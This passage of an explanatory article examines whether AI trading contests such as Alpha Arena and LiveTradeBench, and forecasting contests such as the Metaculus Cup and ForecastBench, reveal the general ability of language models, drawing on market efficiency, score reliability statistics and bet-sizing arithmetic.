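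**Unseen problems.** Nobody knows tomorrow's prices, so no model can have memorized them. Ordinary benchmarks lose this advantage after their first use because, as Ross points out, testers have to send the questions to the company that owns the model. But every question about the future has the same advantage, including who will win an election.

Nof1 wants to do for markets what DeepMind's AlphaZero did for Go, but a trading profit is weaker evidence of skill against adaptive opponents than a win at Go. The stronger Go player usually wins, and one with a 400-point lead on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, should score about 91% of the possible points. A trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2, more than twice that of the S&P 500 fund in Gencay's study, makes money on only about 55% of days. The trader's opponents are also anonymous, so a profit could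 come from outsmarting professionals or from trading against careless amateurs.

Unlike an exam, trading tests whether an agent can make a long sequence of decisions while dealing with the results of earlier ones. But Alpha Arena's agents saw little of their own history, which Nof1 acknowledges limited their ability to learn from mistakes. A few large bets can also affect the final result more than hundreds of other decisions. About two and a half days into the contest, Qwen's only open position was a bet on ether worth four times its account, according to Empire.

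Trading profit has no fixed maximum, unlike an exam score, but large orders move prices, which limits how much any strategy can earn. Prediction itself may also have a limit. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think people are already nearly as accurate as chance allows. If the same is true of prices, a much more intelligent model would earn little more than a good analyst.

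### Why a capable agent can fail to beat the market

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect available information. If a company reports good news and everyone can see that its shares are worth $110 instead of $100, buyers push the price to $110 almost immediately. A model that reads the report perfectly an hour later earns nothing from it.

Prices can't reflect all available information, though. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if they did, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would stop reflecting it. They concluded that prices must leave just enough profit to cover the cost of gathering information.

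Suppose mistakes in prices are worth $10 million a year, split equally among the firms that find them, and the research costs each firm $1 million a year. Five firms would each collect $2 million and make a $1 million profit, so more firms would enter. Ten firms would each collect $1 million and break even. An eleventh firm would lose money even if its analysts were just as good.

Trading profit is an odd measure of ability because an agent that trades at random and a competent agent that knows only what everyone else knows both have an expected alpha of zero before costs. The competent agent would score far higher on an exam, but it can expect positive alpha only if its ability exceeds that of the traders who set the price.

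If anyone can rent the same good model for a few dollars a day, the stock price will soon reflect that model's reading of a company report. A future model could therefore be far better than today's and still earn no more, because competing traders would be using it too.

Human professionals face the same problem, and most actively managed funds trail the market, according to ThinkAdvisor. The economist William Sharpe explained why with arithmetic. Suppose the market returns 10%. Index funds hold a slice of the whole market, so they earn 10% before costs. The other investors together hold the rest of the market in the same proportions, so they also average 10% before costs. If they pay 1% in costs, they average 9%. That average would be the same if every fund manager became twice as intelligent.

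Arena agents also lack much of what professional traders have. According to Izydorczyk, the former hedge fund data scientist, funds that predict price moves over minutes to days research trading signals, build portfolios and analyze trading costs separately, and a person can spend a whole career on any one. Many of these funds' practical techniques have never been published, so a model can't have learned them from its training data. Failure under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

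Heavy losses are more informative, because a trader without skill can avoid them by holding cash or an index fund. An agent that loses half its account has either failed to recognize that it had no edge or taken too much risk despite knowing that. The harness is partly responsible even for these failures. In Alpha Arena, the models read in their prompt that they were receiving "predictive signals so you can discover alpha", although nobody had shown that the signals predicted anything.

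### Why an agent can profit without general ability

Many trading profits come from market exposure or luck, and even a real edge can come from a narrow ability. High-frequency trading programs make money through speed, without understanding language. In Wang's stock backtests, a trend rule that fits in a few lines of code earned more than every language model in two of three periods.

Alexander's post reports two recent claims of success. The founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, in which bets on rises and falls offset each other so that the market's direction hardly affects returns. Alexander believes both claims, but his only evidence was the companies' own statements, and both companies sell AI forecasts.

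If the Kalshi story is true, luck is a poor explanation. When every bet is fair, the chance of turning *x* dollars into *y* dollars before losing everything is at most *x* / *y*. For turning $35 into $2 million, the limit is about 1 in 57,000, and fees would make it lower. The stock result is much easier to explain by luck, as Alexander acknowledges.

The Kalshi profit doesn't show that the AI had better judgment than good human forecasters. Alexander thinks much of the advantage came from speed and diligence. A person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and estimate the right probability, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week. The founder didn't expect to repeat the feat, which would have taken the account past $100 billion. He said the AI had already taken the easy profits, and similar AIs had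 started competing for the rest.

An agent's performance after it loses its edge tells us more about its general ability than its original profit does. A narrow trick stops working once competitors copy it. If the same agent then found a different source of profit in another market, without its developers rebuilding it, general ability would be a much better explanation than a narrow trick.

Testers can look for other signs of general ability by giving several models the same harness and public data, and delaying every order equally so that speed doesn't help. The result would be strongest if newer general models beat older ones on the same days, in unrelated markets and in both rising and falling periods, after subtracting costs and adjusting for exposure. Their profits should also shrink when the tester swaps headlines between companies, as Wang did.

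Trading results are also better evidence of a model's general capability when the model makes the important decisions. *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* summarizes *The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026), which recommends using language models only to extract information from news and company filings. Separate quantitative models would make the predictions, and other programs would set position sizes and place the orders. This may well be the best way to make money with a language model, but the profit would be weak evidence of the language model's judgment.

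### Do general benchmarks predict trading results?

Yu and colleagues concluded from LiveTradeBench that high general ability doesn't imply strong trading performance. They found that LMArena scores had a correlation of 0.05 with stock returns (95% interval roughly −0.4 to 0.5) and −0.38 with Polymarket returns (roughly −0.7 to 0.1). With only 21 models, both estimates are very uncertain, and the stock result is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

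HKU's team reached a similar conclusion, saying the results of its currency test "do not fully align" with its earlier reasoning rankings. The team doesn't report a correlation, so this could mean anything from a slight mismatch to no relationship. The test also covered only ten models.

Random variation in returns can hide a strong relationship. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between models. Noise weakens an observed correlation according to this formula:

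observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Suppose general ability and trading skill have a true correlation of 0.7, the benchmark has no noise, and the trading score has a reliability of 0.1. The expected observed correlation is 0.7 × √0.1, or about 0.22. With 21 models, the observed correlation would be 0.05 or lower about a quarter of the time.

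Longer tests are more reliable. The table assumes that 50 trading days give a reliability of 0.1 and that the models' skill stays constant. The last column shows how many models a tester would need for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

| Length of trading test | Reliability | Expected correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trading days | 0.10 | 0.22 | about 160 |
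| 1 year | 0.36 | 0.42 | about 43 |
| 7 years | 0.80 | 0.63 | about 18 |

The reliability of 0.1 is an assumption, but LiveTradeBench's stock returns suggest that it is plausible. The 21 returns had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. A typical account's volatility was about 10.5% a year, or 4.7% over 50 trading days. If any two accounts' returns had a correlation of 0.92, luck alone would produce a spread of 4.7 × √(1 − 0.92), or 1.3 points. That would account for all of the observed spread, so the reliability would be zero. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be about 0.4. Yu and colleagues don't report the correlation, but it was probably high, because every agent chose from the same 15 stocks and none could sell short.

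Alpha Arena's rankings also look unreliable. After two and a half days, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude were each up by more than 20%, while GPT-5 and Gemini were down by about 30%. The rank correlation between the models' early returns and their returns over the rest of the contest is −0.43 or −0.03, depending on which published list of final balances is right. Early success clearly didn't predict later success, but six models and one market reversal are too little evidence to settle whether the rankings are reliable.

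Noise explains the Polymarket result less well. If the expected correlation were 0.22, a value as low as −0.38 would occur less than 1% of the time with 21 independent accounts. But the accounts weren't independent. On October 13, for example, most agents abruptly switched from betting against a ceasefire in Ukraine in 2025 to betting on one, and didn't profit from the change. When many models make the same bet, one event can move much of the ranking at once, so a misleading correlation is more likely than calculated. It is also possible that the models people prefer to chat with really do make worse bets. LMArena measures users' preferences, which aren't the same as reasoning ability.

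Yu and colleagues also concluded that large reasoning models have no trading advantage, naming DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's o3. Their results are mixed, since o3 had the second-best stock return. Comparing models from the same family is cleaner. DeepSeek-R1 earned less than DeepSeek-V3.1 in both markets, and Qwen's thinking version earned less than its standard version in both. But the gaps in stocks were only 0.4 and 1.7 points, and two pairs of models are too few for a general conclusion.

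Some evidence suggests that general ability does help when the score is less noisy. Bencsik and colleagues' prediction task scored models on many predictions instead of a few large trades. The stronger Claude models outscored the weaker ones when the prompt left the method open.

### Forecasting gives a clearer signal

Forecasting contests share the main advantage of markets, since nobody knows the answers in advance. Their results are also less noisy than trading results, because everyone answers the same questions, the topics are often unrelated, and no single bet can wipe out a contestant.

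In these contests, AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The news agency AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. Two months before the win, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest.

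A single Cup is still a noisy test because it has only about 50 questions. Preseen's AI came third in the spring contest, but in July its main entry was about 40th in the summer one. Only two of the spring's top ten human contestants were in the summer top ten at that point.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026, for Metaculus) reports a more careful comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be about six points in either direction.

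The results are precise enough to show progress. The bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The 2025 gap was statistically significant, but the change between the last two contests wasn't. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bot team's results may also overstate how well a typical bot performs, because the team contained the top ten of 274. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

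A second benchmark supports the same conclusion. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. But the comparison is less certain because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It planned to collect new predictions in fall 2026.

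General ability seems to matter in forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. An earlier Metaculus analysis, described in Alexander's July post, estimated that a specialized forecasting harness helped as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Both comparisons depend on newer general models forecasting better than older ones. Nobody has shown a similarly clear trend in trading profits.

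### What trading needs besides good forecasts

A forecaster can do very well in a contest by tying with professionals, but a trader who agrees with the market price earns nothing and still pays trading costs. To make money, the trader has to disagree with the price, be right often enough, and bet a sensible amount.

The last requirement can matter more than the forecast. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, gives the share of an account that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For a contract that costs *m* dollars and pays $1 with probability *q*, that share is

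*f* = (*q* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

If a contract costs 60 cents and the true chance that it pays out is 65%, the best share of the account to bet is 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%. The table shows what typically happens to an account after 50 such bets in a row when the agent's probability is exactly right every time.

| Share of the account in each bet | Typical result after 50 bets |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | +30% |
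| 25% | −2% |
| 50% | −94% |

All three agents would have the same perfect forecasting record. This could partly explain why AI systems do so well in forecasting contests while most of LiveTradeBench's agents lost money on Polymarket, although those agents also used older models and a simpler harness. Testers can separate forecasting skill from betting skill by asking for a probability before each order, then recalculating the profits as if the agent had sized every bet by the Kelly rule. If the recalculated account makes money and the real one doesn't, the problem is the agent's betting rather than its forecasts.

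Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models are good at research and at choosing tools, but misjudge how much each influence on a stock matters. He said they also mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes, and trade too often.

An agent managing several positions also needs to make conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first. For example, an agent that holds both Bitcoin and ether needs to know how far ether is likely to fall if Bitcoin drops 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI systems still trail top superforecasters on these questions. This weakness would barely show in the results of an ordinary forecasting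 contest, but it could cause large losses in a leveraged account.

### Older models and silent firms

Public trading results also lag behind the technology. LiveTradeBench included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which were already dated in August 2025, and DXRG ran most of its agents on inexpensive Qwen models. Forecasting bots went from a 20-point deficit to a near tie within a year, so a trading result from 2025 may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But better forecasts alone won't fix oversized bets or excessive trading.

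Izydorczyk argues that the owners of the best trading agents gain more by keeping them secret, so those agents may never enter a contest. He thinks language models are almost certainly speeding up research at hedge funds already. He also thinks outsiders have an opportunity, because established quantitative funds are slow to abandon methods that have worked.

Some people do talk about their trading profits, as Preseen and FutureSearch show. Both companies sell forecasts, so publicity brings them customers, and Preseen's founder had little left to protect once the easy profits on Kalshi were gone. A fund that earns all its money from trading lacks these reasons to publicize its results. The public record therefore probably overrepresents failed contest entries and success stories from companies with something to sell.

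Funds would keep quiet whether their agents made or lost money, so their silence isn't evidence of hidden success. What firms do with their own money is more informative. As of May 2026, JPMorgan, the hedge fund Balyasny and other large firms used AI in nearly every other part of their business, but the industry still kept people involved when trading real money, according to ThinkAdvisor. This suggests that most firms didn't yet have an agent that clearly traded better alone, because a fund with such an agent would have a strong reason to let it trade alone. However, regulation and caution also keep people involved.
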